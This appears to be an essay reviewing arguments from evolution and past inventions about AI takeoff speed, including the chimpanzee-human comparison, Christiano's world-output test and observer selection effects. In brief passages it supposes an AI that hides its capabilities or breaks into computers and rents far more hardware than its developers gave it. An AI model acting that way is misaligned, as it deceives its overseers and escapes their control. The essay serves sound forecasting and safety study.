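# Evolution and past breakthroughs as arguments about how AI will develop

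## What is disputed, and the terms of the dispute

Nobody has yet watched artificial intelligence (AI) go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, so people who forecast how that would happen often look to past events that resemble it. They draw mostly on natural selection, which produced human beings, and on the history of invention, especially a few breakthroughs, such as nuclear fission and powered flight, that seem to have arrived all at once. Writers on AI safety have argued from both since at least 2008, and they still disagree about what either shows.

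Part of the disagreement is about capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. The question is whether capabilities will jump suddenly or rise gradually during "takeoff," the usual name for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The rest of the disagreement is about alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Engineers can train a system until it behaves well on every test they give it, but those results don't show whether it pursues the intended goals or others that happened to earn the same scores.

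*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how the answer to the capabilities question changes what people should do now. In its account, if capabilities climb gradually, everyone will see it coming, researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments will have time to act. Competition among many firms and states will then shape the outcome more than any single developer. If capabilities jump, there will be little warning, and researchers will need working alignment methods in advance because they will have no chance for trial and error. Whoever builds the first such system may also control what follows.

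A jump would also make alignment harder. According to *takes on takeoff*, an online essay, research done before a jump may not transfer to the systems that come after it, because those systems differ in kind. Methods in which one AI supervises a slightly smarter one also depend on the gap between the two being small. *Continuity Assumptions*, another essay, argues that gradual progress lets overseers notice a dangerous trend steepening and slow down or halt, but that "Continuity does not solve alignment." A person can therefore expect both a smooth takeoff and AI systems that end up with the wrong goals.

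### The 2008 debate and the main parties

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were the first to argue at length about both kinds of precedent. They debated them in blog posts in late 2008, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, the transcript of an in-person debate from 2011, and a later technical report by Yudkowsky. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly. The posts cover most of the precedents that people argue about today, including the origin of life, the step from other primates to humans, the spread of farming and industry, and the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942.

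Yudkowsky expects a sudden takeoff and thinks alignment is very hard. Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, shares that outlook and coined the phrase "sharp left turn" for a point at which an AI's capabilities generalise widely but its alignment does not. Hanson expected AI to transform the world the way farming and industry did, through many inventions by many people over decades or longer.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has since become the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, chiefly through Christiano (2018), *Takeoff speeds*, though he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He and Yudkowsky debated the question on a Discord server in September 2021.

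Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that gathers historical evidence relevant to the future of AI, including a survey of sudden jumps in past technology. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has debated Yudkowsky and written about what human evolution implies about takeoff. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, argues that natural selection is a poor model of how engineers train AI systems, and that the pessimists' conclusions about alignment do not follow from it.

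### Sudden, fast and soon

These people have often talked past one another, because "fast takeoff" can mean at least three things.

It can mean that progress is sudden. A discontinuity is a single advance that puts some measure of progress well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a machine's score has risen by ten points a year for decades and one new design adds two hundred points, the discontinuity is twenty years. Continuous progress has no such jumps.

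It can also mean that the trend is steep. If the same score begins to rise by fifty points a year through many small improvements, progress is fast but there has been no jump. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* separates these two senses and adds a third measure, the clock time that the whole process takes. A jump matters most for whether one company or government could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Short clock time matters for whether people could react after the first clear warning. Smooth, slow progress has its own danger, since people may get used to each change and fail to notice how far things have gone.

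Lastly, people use "fast" to mean that powerful AI will arrive soon. The mix-up is common enough that Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, asked people to say "smooth" instead of "slow". For a long time he had taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that lasts longer on the calendar. He now thinks a smooth takeoff may well be quicker, because AI is already speeding up AI research well before the end. Sammy Martin (2020), in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, likewise concluded that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a gradual path gets there earlier than a sudden one does.

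Whether a change counts as sudden depends on the scale and the measure. Martin's example is world output over the last ten thousand years, which roughly follows a hyperbolic curve, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. A historian could call this growth continuous because a single curve fits it, or discontinuous because the Industrial Revolution looks abrupt on a scale of millennia. Martin calls such curves "continuous, but fast" and reserves "discontinuous" for a jump in AI's capability or in its rate of improvement.

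Whether progress looks sudden can depend just as much on the choice of measure. The Astral Codex Ten overview illustrates Yudkowsky's position with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. The two years look alike on a graph of IQ, but nobody has that graph at the time, and the second year looks like a jump on the measures people care about.

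### A test based on world output

Christiano proposed a way to make the disagreement testable. He calls takeoff slow if world output (the total value of what the world produces) doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the four years didn't have to end first, nearly any takeoff would count as slow, because a four-year period containing the one-year doubling would also show a doubling. He expects the same pattern earlier on, with a doubling in eight years before a doubling in two.

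If output grows at a steady annual rate *g*, it doubles in *n* years when (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows 2.8 per cent a year. Doubling in eight years requires annual growth of 9 per cent, doubling in four years requires 19 per cent, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff thus includes several years in which the world economy grows at almost seven times its present rate, followed by even faster growth. He expects the gap between AI that brings 50 per cent annual growth and AI that brings 100 per cent to last years, rather than months or decades. His slow takeoff would be a moderate one under the earlier definitions in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

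Would a takeoff that fails the test be without precedent? Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, checked historical estimates of world output to see whether every doubling in *n* years had followed an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. He found two apparent exceptions:

- Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, a period of 1,000 years, and had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period of 6,000 years, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000. This stretch takes in the beginning of agriculture.

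Economists reconstruct figures for such remote periods from very little evidence, and Kokotajlo is less certain about the older case. He had to estimate a doubling time of about 45,000 years for the preceding period from the slow growth at its end. But if the estimates are roughly right, the world economy has broken Christiano's pattern at least once, though not in the last five thousand years.

The test tracks economic output, so it may miss years of AI improvement, and this weakness affects every argument that relies on it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point about an AI sector that grows smoothly from a tiny base and has little effect on total output until shortly before it dominates. One reply to that essay gives a numerical example. Suppose AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every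 year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from matching human output to three times human output, which takes the total from 2 units to 4. Over the four years before that, AI grew from about one eightieth of human output to parity. That nearly doubles the total by itself, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest, so the test classes the takeoff as slow.

If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and the total goes from 1.125 units to 2.25. In the preceding four years the economy has grown by perhaps a quarter, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI output still followed a smooth exponential curve throughout, so failing the test does not prove that there was a discontinuity.

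According to the Astral Codex Ten overview, Yudkowsky has further reasons to distrust economic output as a measure. Regulators may keep useful AI off the market for years, and an AI with hostile aims might hide what it can do. In both cases, economic growth would stay normal while AI capabilities increased.

### Natural selection and the training of AI

The arguments from evolution compare two processes that make gradual improvements. Natural selection requires variation among the organisms in a population, at least some of it heritable (Gildenhuys, 2024). Organisms whose inherited traits help them survive and reproduce leave more descendants, so those traits become common without any foresight over many generations.

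Biologists often measure success in this process by inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an organism's own offspring together with those of its relatives, each weighted by how closely related they are. The relatives matter because they carry copies of the same genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* give the simple rule, due to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, for when selection favours helping kin at a cost to oneself:

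*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so a gene for helping a sibling can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses.

Engineers build most modern AI systems with a different method, called gradient descent. These systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on examples and calculates the loss, a number that is higher the worse the network does. It then works out, for every parameter at once, which small change would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the cycle many times. In symbols, each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇*L*(θ), where *L* is the loss, ∇*L* points in the direction in which the loss rises most steeply,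 and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

In both cases an outer optimisation process produces an inner learner, a system that can then learn or solve problems on its own.

| | Human evolution | Training a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| What changes | Genes in a population | Parameters of a network |
| What the process favours | Inclusive genetic fitness | A better score in training |
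| Inner learner | The human brain | The trained model |

The inner learner may come to pursue a proxy for its own sake, rather than what the outer process favours. A proxy here is something that went along with success while the outer process was at work. The human liking for sweet food is a familiar example. Yudkowsky and Soares fear the equivalent in AI.

### What makes an argument an analogy

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, compare an electric circuit to household plumbing. The plumbing is the source, the more familiar case, and the circuit is the target, the case someone wants to understand. Water and electricity have little in common as substances, but pressure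 drives water through a pipe much as voltage drives current through a wire. A person who knows that a narrower pipe lets less water through can therefore guess that a thinner wire will carry less current. This guess is the feature carried over from source to target, and its reliability depends on how well the relation behind it holds in both cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes between using analogies to suggest ideas and using them to justify ideas. Almost nobody objects to the first use. If human evolution prompts a researcher to check whether a trained model has learned a proxy for its training objective, the comparison has been useful whatever the result. The dispute is over the second use, such as offering evolution or nuclear fission as a reason to believe a forecast about AI. Forecasters sometimes rely on a group of past cases,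 called a reference class, instead of a single case.

Critics can dispute an argument of this kind by denying either that the past event happened as described or that whatever produced the relevant feature in the past is present in AI development. The same event can also be used in largely separate arguments. Human evolution is used to argue that capabilities can rise suddenly, based on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, and that trained systems will acquire unintended goals, based on the gap between what people want and what spreads their genes. A good objection to one of these arguments may not affect the other, so critics have to keep track of which feature is at issue.

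## The jump from chimpanzees to humans as evidence for sudden gains

Humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees, their closest living relatives, make simple tools from twigs and stones. People who expect AI capabilities to jump often start from this contrast. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The human and chimpanzee lines split only a few million years ago, a short time in evolution.
2. The genetic and anatomical changes since the split were modest.
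3. The difference in what the two species can do is vast.
4. So a modest change in the design or size of a brain produced a vast gain in ability.
5. That gain came from how intelligence works and not from some peculiarity of natural selection, so AI developers will meet it too.
6. So a small further step in AI design or scale may bring a vast gain.

Biologists can check the first three claims. Step 5 carries the conclusion over to AI.

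### What changed after the split

Most estimates date the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to six to eight million years ago, a few hundred thousand generations. Nervous systems have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and the human lineage has been separate for only about 1 per cent of that time. Where geneticists can line up human and chimpanzee DNA letter by letter, a little over 1 per cent of the letters differ. Counting inserted and deleted stretches raises the difference to around 5 per cent. These percentages are a poor guide to differences in ability, because a few changes in the genes that control growth can alter a whole organ.

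| | Chimpanzee | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | about 400 cm³ | about 1,350 cm³ |
| Neurons in the whole brain | about 28 billion (estimated) | about 86 billion |

The human brain is thus three to three and a half times as large as a chimpanzee's, though people in the AI debate often say four. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted neurons in many primate species and found that the number rises roughly in step with brain mass. Humans have about as many as expected for a primate brain of that size, so in this sense the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. But a count of neurons doesn't show how they are wired, so it can't establish whether humans owe their abilities to size or to better organisation.

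*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) argues that the brain's basic plan could not have changed much in the time available. A mutation that helps only in the presence of another cannot spread until the other is common. Many independent mutations can spread at once, but a complex new organ requires a long series of mutations that depend on earlier ones. A gene that raises fitness by 3 per cent needs about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000.

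The third claim is harder to define precisely, because "what the two species can do" mixes the abilities of individuals with those of whole populations. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans communicate much better. Yudkowsky points out that crediting more of the Moon landing to population size and language leaves less to credit to the power of a single human brain. Many critics think accumulated culture explains most of the gap.

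### A cascade or a last gear

Yudkowsky offered two explanations for the gap during his 2008 debate with Hanson. One, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, is a "cascade", a series of improvements in which each leads to the next. He guesses that human ancestors became better at modelling one another and then themselves, which made language possible, and that language led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. He admits that nobody can tell the actual order from the fossils.

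In this account, natural selection works at a constant rate, but human ancestors had reached a point where one small change made several more valuable ones possible. Yudkowsky interprets the spread of farming similarly. Settled farmers traded repeatedly, trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. Food surpluses and cities also let some people spend their lives on one subject. Each step was a different invention, unlike the identical events that repeat in a nuclear chain reaction.

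A cascade is continuous progress that looks like a jump only from a distance, since no single advance produces the whole gain. If AI developed this way, developers would see a quick series of improvements, and their time to react would depend on how long each one took. Yudkowsky expects ideas to cascade more easily than genes, because people who find a good idea look for others near it, whereas natural selection only acts on small variations of what already exists.

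Yudkowsky's other explanation is a threshold: general intelligence might be like a machine that becomes far more powerful once its last gear is in place. That would be a discontinuity in the full sense, because an AI system could remain mediocre for years and then gain enormously from a few final adjustments. Yudkowsky called the evidence for this only a light suggestion. He noted that a few million years is long enough for much complex adaptation, so the gap between chimpanzees and humans might instead have come from a cascade of changes. Natural selection also could not have built a nearly complete machine around a missing part, since every intermediate form had to be useful in its own right.

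Anyone who believes in a threshold therefore has to say what the final changes were. Yudkowsky suggested that the brain became able to model or control itself. He also considered a change in motivation, in which more curious individuals put their existing brainpower to new uses. If the change was in motivation, he would not expect AI to jump at the same point, and would expect it to be more useful at early stages than human prehistory suggests.

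The fossil record fits a cascade, in which each change led to others, better than a single decisive change. Stone tools go back more than two and a half million years, and several extinct species had brains between a chimpanzee's and a modern human's in size. Comparing only the two living species leaves out these intermediate ones. If *Homo erectus* were still alive, the difference between chimpanzees and humans would look more gradual.

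Yudkowsky did not claim that the comparison proved much. In *Surprised by Brains*, another post from the debate, he imagines two observers who have never seen intelligence arguing over whether early humans will amount to anything. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of the genome and should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The believer lists possible causes of a larger difference, including learning that compounds during childhood, slightly better abstraction, a feedback loop and a critical threshold, but cannot say which is right. When a reader questioned whether this was a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it was. He wanted to show how absurd the rise of humans would have seemed beforehand. The example shows that such a thing is possible, but not how probable it is.

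Another objection, from a reply to the same post, is that useful genes almost never pass from one species to another, so chimpanzees could not pick up the improvements that human ancestors stumbled on. People do copy one another's inventions, which limits how far an inventor can pull ahead. Yudkowsky himself later made the same point, writing that hominids (here, humans and their extinct relatives) would not have left other primates far behind if hominid genetic improvements had spread to those primates. The size of the gap between humans and chimpanzees therefore reflects isolation as well as fast progress. Isolation is irrelevant to whether AI capabilities will jump, but it matters a great deal for whether one AI project could leave the rest behind.

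### Brain growth and the returns on intelligence

By 2013 Yudkowsky relied less on the jump and more on the growth of the brain over millions of years. He wanted to know whether intelligence became harder to improve as it increased. If it did, an AI trying to improve itself might soon run out of worthwhile changes.

His evidence is a marginal return, economists' term for the extra benefit from one more unit of investment. A body has a limited supply of energy to divide among the brain, the immune system and everything else. If an extra unit of energy did more for survival and reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favour individuals whose bodies shifted energy towards immunity. Over time, this should make the marginal returns roughly equal.

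The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19 per cent, and further thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favour a slightly smaller brain, freeing energy for other uses. But hominid brains grew, so Yudkowsky infers that better mental "algorithms", or ways of processing information, made additional brain tissue more valuable. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting because the same money buys more light.

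In a simple model of brain growth, the amount of cognitive work is *ab*, where *a* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *b* is the size of the brain, and *V*(*ab*) is the benefit to fitness. Selection enlarges the brain until the marginal benefit, *aV*′(*ab*), equals the fitness burden of another unit of tissue. If *V* is a logarithm, the marginal benefit is 1/*b*, so better algorithms leave the best brain size unchanged. Better algorithms shrink the brain if the benefit levels off faster than a logarithm, and enlarge it if the benefit levels off more slowly. Growth driven by better algorithms therefore implies that the benefits of more thinking were not falling off sharply. A richer diet could also have enlarged the brain, by reducing the burden of each unit of tissue, and growth from that cause would be much weaker evidence about the benefits of more thinking.

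Even on Yudkowsky's reading, the conclusion is mostly qualitative. He thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the algorithms, because the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection. If making an early hominid's brain four times larger had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done so much sooner. He also does not think the trend toward larger brains continued to the present. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so selection for size alone has not been strong lately. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and other factors such as childhood nutrition may account for some of that. He does think the record refutes the claim that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware, because the path from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, to modern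 humans did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size.

He makes a similar argument from timing. About 3.2 million years passed between the *Australopithecus* fossils he starts from and *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, he would expect the second interval to have been far longer. Brain size grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate over time.

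One objection is that the later period may have involved more selection. As hominids came to compete by outwitting one another, a larger share of selection probably acted on the brain, so each gain could have taken a great deal of selection despite taking few years. Yudkowsky answers with two results from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so, where *N* is the population size. Halving the benefit halves the mutation's chance of spreading and doubles the time it takes, so if improvements to the brain had become much less valuable, evolution would have nearly stopped. He allows a partial exception if people competed for the cleverest mates. A tiny mental advantage could then have brought a disproportionate reproductive reward, which would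 be weak evidence of how useful intelligence is to an AI.

This reply preserves the claim that returns did not diminish sharply, but it weakens the argument for a sudden gain. In 2008 Yudkowsky described constant selection suddenly yielding more. In 2013 he thought that selection on the brain had almost certainly intensified, and he accepted that a large amount of selection with merely proportional returns could have produced a large mental gap. If so, step 4 of the argument looks much less secure, because the change seems modest only when measured in years or by gross anatomy. Christiano goes further and argues that evolution had hardly been selecting for technology or culture before humans appeared.

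Yudkowsky still expects a fast takeoff because he thinks an AI that can do AI research would set the pace of its own improvement, with each gain speeding up the next. Natural selection improved brains from outside, at a pace that did not depend on how clever those brains were. If steady outside pressure was enough to keep improving hominid brains, he reasons, then a mind working on its own design should either stall early or accelerate rapidly. Human evolution is evidence only about the returns from improving brains. The feedback loop needs separate evidence, because no hominid ever redesigned its own brain.

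### What a new design and more hardware would each do

People who cite the chimpanzee comparison often don't say whether humans' greater abilities came from a better design or a larger brain. AI Impacts treats these as two arguments, which it calls "hominid variation" and "brain scaling", in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities).

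The hominid variation argument covers the whole difference between humans and their relatives, whatever caused it. Over a short evolutionary distance, the returns rose sharply somewhere near human level, so AI research may see a similar jump. If a design change caused the jump, AI systems could be unimpressive shortly before developers find that change, and more computing power would not help them get there early. AI Impacts objects that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at, so a chimpanzee-sized brain built for those things might be only somewhat worse at them than a human brain. AI developers aiming at such abilities would then build many useful intermediate systems along the way.

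If engineers took 80 years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus*, Yudkowsky would be astonished if they then needed another 90 to match modern humans, because evolution took much longer over the earlier part. In his view, most of the machinery would already exist, and human intelligence would be a small addition to what humans share with chimpanzees. This holds only if engineers build something like a *Homo erectus* mind. As Yudkowsky notes, chess programs beat people by methods that do not carry over to other abilities, and AI might equal *Homo erectus* on most tasks in the same narrow way.

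The brain-scaling argument rests on the assumption that brain size accounts for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. If a roughly threefold increase had such a large effect, AI developers should get disproportionately better systems by using more hardware.

That alone does not predict a jump, however. Suppose that doubling the hardware triples some measure of performance. Developers who know this will already be using as much hardware as is worth buying, and performance will rise as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. If the amount they can afford doubles every year, performance will triple every year, which is very fast but continuous. As AI Impacts argues, scale produces a jump only if the opportunity to use more hardware at a profit appears suddenly, for instance because someone has discovered an algorithm that can exploit it.

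Yudkowsky has described ways this could happen. A slowly improving AI might learn to break into poorly defended computers across the internet, or earn enough money to rent far more machines than its developers had given it. Or an incautious group, excited by early results, might run an existing design on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. In each case the jump comes from hardware that was available but unused, and the size of the human brain has no bearing on how much such hardware there will be.

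AI Impacts currently finds both arguments weak but says what would change its mind. It wants to know on which measures individual humans are radically better than apes, and whether evolution was selecting for those abilities, even indirectly. It also asks how much individual intelligence contributed to human success compared with the ability to share innovations, and how brain size relates to particular skills.

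### A single case that observers were bound to see

Even if all the biology is right, human-level intelligence has evolved only once that we know of. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that his cascade had a sample size of one and came from a process very unlike human thought. Octopuses, crows and elephants each evolved considerable intelligence independently, and none of them built a civilisation.

The single case is also biased. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine a related argument, that engineers should be able to create human-level AI because blind evolution created human intelligence. They imagine that human-level intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In both cases, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved. Because of this observer selection effect, our existence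 alone may tell us nothing about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

Whether it does tell us something depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose ten people are created if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that actually exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent of people are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours possibilities with more people in them. That makes tails a hundred times likelier before you look at the room number, and seeing the number brings the odds back to even.

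The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be far more observers like us. But it favours this view almost regardless of the biological evidence, and it has other consequences that many people reject. For example, it implies that anyone who gives any chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us should be certain that such a world exists. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that we evolved is not evidence for or against the view that intelligence evolves easily, so one has to look for evidence that the selection effect does not distort.

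Shulman and Bostrom look to other intelligent animals for evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. Observers must have intelligent ancestors, but they could exist without intelligent octopuses, so octopuses are more informative. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Complex learning and tool use evolved on both branches, so getting that far from a primitive nervous system was probably not a fluke. We have no second example of a species going on to reach human-level intelligence, perhaps because the first to do so takes over the niche. Humans have driven many other species to extinction and no other hominid survives, so observers might find no other species as intelligent as themselves even if the last step is easy.

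More evidence comes from timing. A "hard step" is an evolutionary change that would, on average, take longer than a planet stays habitable. Hanson compared such steps to locks that people must pick by trial and error within one hour. Some locks would normally take ten or a hundred hours, so nearly everyone fails. Among the few who open every lock, each hard lock takes about the same time regardless of difficulty, and a similar amount of time is left at the end.

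In the simplest model, if a planet completes *n* hard steps while it is habitable, the probability that it finishes them within the first fraction *f* of its habitable period is *f*ⁿ. Humans arrived roughly four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. The probability of finishing that early is (4/5)⁷, or about 21 per cent, with seven hard steps, and practically zero with hundreds. The steps in the model are also hundreds of millions of years apart on average, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

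Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion from the same model: he thinks the interval is too short to contain even one hard step. The disagreement depends on when the wait for that step began. If the step required a brain as advanced as the common ancestor's, evolution completed it in a few million years when hundreds of millions would be typical, which is implausible. But if the much older brains of monkeys were advanced enough, the wait could have been long and the breakthrough recent. For this reason, Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, treats a hard step between clever animals and humans as one of the main possibilities.

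Whether evolution needed luck to get from apes to humans matters less for the size of the gain than for how long AI developers might take to reach it. If evolution needed great luck to get past the ape stage, AI research could stall for a long time at an equivalent point and still make a vast gain when someone found the missing improvement. If it didn't, the short interval between apes and humans is better evidence that the distance between them is small. Shulman concludes that human-level AI might follow AI at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee with little warning.

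## The reply that natural selection was not selecting for technology

Paul Christiano accepts that humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees in a short time, but he argued in 2018 that the cause was a late change in what natural selection favored. He doesn't expect AI to repeat the jump, because he thinks AI developers won't change what they reward in the same way. Richard Ngo's 2020 critique, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, quotes this argument at length and names it the "changing selection pressures argument".

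### How the argument works

How many offspring a chimpanzee leaves depends little on its ability to make technology, do science or build up knowledge over generations, so selection on chimpanzees has hardly acted on those abilities. Christiano allows for some overlap between them and the abilities chimpanzees need, since otherwise humans would never have evolved. But he would not be surprised if a few simple changes made chimpanzees much better at all three.

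The reproductive benefit of a skill can also change quickly as a species and its surroundings change. Selection then starts to act on abilities it had barely affected before, and these can improve very fast. Progress may therefore look like a jump when measured by technology, even if it is smooth when measured by reproductive success. Christiano thinks the same is true of human inventions, where rapid changes are common in features that nobody is trying to improve.

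AI developers want useful systems now and will still want them later. Because they work on usefulness, Christiano expects it to rise smoothly. He grants that something like a change in selection pressure often happens within a single training run, but doesn't think it happens to the field as a whole.

One could object that selection has always favoured reproductive success, and technology has made humans enormously successful, so selection was in effect favouring technology all along and progress still jumped. Christiano replies that selection doesn't favour a trait for letting an animal's distant descendants take over the planet if the trait does nothing for the animals that carry it now. Intelligence also benefits groups of humans much more than it benefits any one person, and selection acts mainly on individuals. Someone who teaches the next generation, for example, gains very little personally.

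### An invented example

Suppose an animal has two traits, general cleverness and skill at passing on knowledge. In each period, selection can add either 1 point of cleverness or 10 points of skill, and it always adds whichever increases fitness more. A point of cleverness always adds 1 to fitness. A point of skill adds nothing for the first 90 periods. Then the animals start to live in larger groups, and each point of skill adds 0.12.

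| Period | Cleverness | Passing on knowledge | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 95 | 90 | 50 | 96 |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 102 |

Fitness rises by 1 a period and then by 1.2, so its rate of growth hardly changes. Someone who looked only at the animals' skill at passing on knowledge would see no improvement for 90 periods and then a rise of 100 points in the next ten.

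If a breeder selected for that skill from the start, the animals would gain 10 points every period, with no jump, and reach 100 points by period 10 instead of period 100. Christiano's view likewise implies that useful AI systems should arrive early. He has said in an interview that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, could conceivably outdo humans at both.

If instead each point of skill at passing on knowledge is worth 0.12 from the beginning, but that skill cannot improve until cleverness reaches 90, the table is exactly the same. The breeder, however, now has to spend 90 periods on cleverness and then meets the same sudden rise that natural selection did. Both versions fit the historical record, but they imply opposite outcomes for anyone who deliberately aims at the trait.

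Christiano also argues that this uncertainty limits what anyone can learn from the chimpanzee comparison. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the evidence, that a late change in selection would produce a gap as large as the human one even if intelligence improves smoothly. The probability of such a gap is then at least *p* if intelligence improves smoothly and at most 1 if it improves in jumps, so observing the gap can multiply the odds in favour of jumps by at most 1/*p*. The odds can at most double if *p* is one half, but could rise twentyfold if *p* is one in twenty.

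Yudkowsky doubts that *p* is high. In his debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he says that theories devised to explain away the few contrary cases often have low prior probability.

### Small steps and steep slopes

An early critic, tristanm, tried to defend the comparison in *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*. He pictures all possible designs for a mind as a landscape, with height representing performance. Natural selection crosses this landscape in small steps, so if intelligence still rose abruptly, he reasons, the landscape must contain cliffs. Developers who aim directly at intelligence would be more likely to run into them, because they look for the direction of fastest improvement. He admits that in some possible landscapes the direct route is smooth and an indirect one is not, and that nobody knows which kind the real one is. He concludes that evolution is weak evidence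 for jumps.

A comment on his post defends Christiano by arguing that if selection didn't consistently favour intelligence until quite recently, the long period of slow progress before that is not evidence about the shape of the landscape. The few million years of progress that followed were fast and may well have been continuous. This seems right, since small steps up an even slope can add up to a large gain over a few hundred thousand generations. The defence removes tristanm's evidence for cliffs, though it doesn't show that there are none.

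### Why other animals lack culture

Ngo tests Christiano's premise by asking why no other species has anything like human culture. He focuses on culture because so much intellectual work builds on other people's knowledge, and because early forms of culture are easier to imagine than early forms of science. He thinks chimpanzees have quite good general abilities, such as memory and abstraction, and quite good social abilities, such as reading emotions, but lack language, imitation and teaching at anything near the human level. Speech organs can't be the whole explanation, because parrots can form words but don't have even a simple language.

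He considers three explanations and gives his credence that each is the most important. He calls the numbers very rough.

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use to a species without near-human abilities in other respects | 40% | A skill may become valuable suddenly once others are in place |
| Selection did not favour cultural skills directly | 45% | Developers who aim at a skill should improve it steadily |
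| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without those other abilities | 15% | A skill may appear quickly once its prerequisites exist |

Only the explanation in the middle row fits Christiano's argument well. The other two resemble the second version of the invented example, and Ngo gives them a combined credence of 55 per cent.

To show how culture could be nearly useless at first, Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. A skill survives as it passes from one individual to the next until somebody gets it wrong. If each attempt to copy it succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of attempts, up to and including the first failure, is

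1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*)

A skill copied with 90 per cent accuracy lasts about 10 transmissions, and at 95 per cent it lasts about 20. The same improvement of five percentage points helps much less when accuracy is low. Going from 50 to 55 per cent only raises the number of transmissions from 2 to about 2.2. Culture could therefore become far more useful to a species that gradually became cleverer or more sociable, and so made fewer mistakes.

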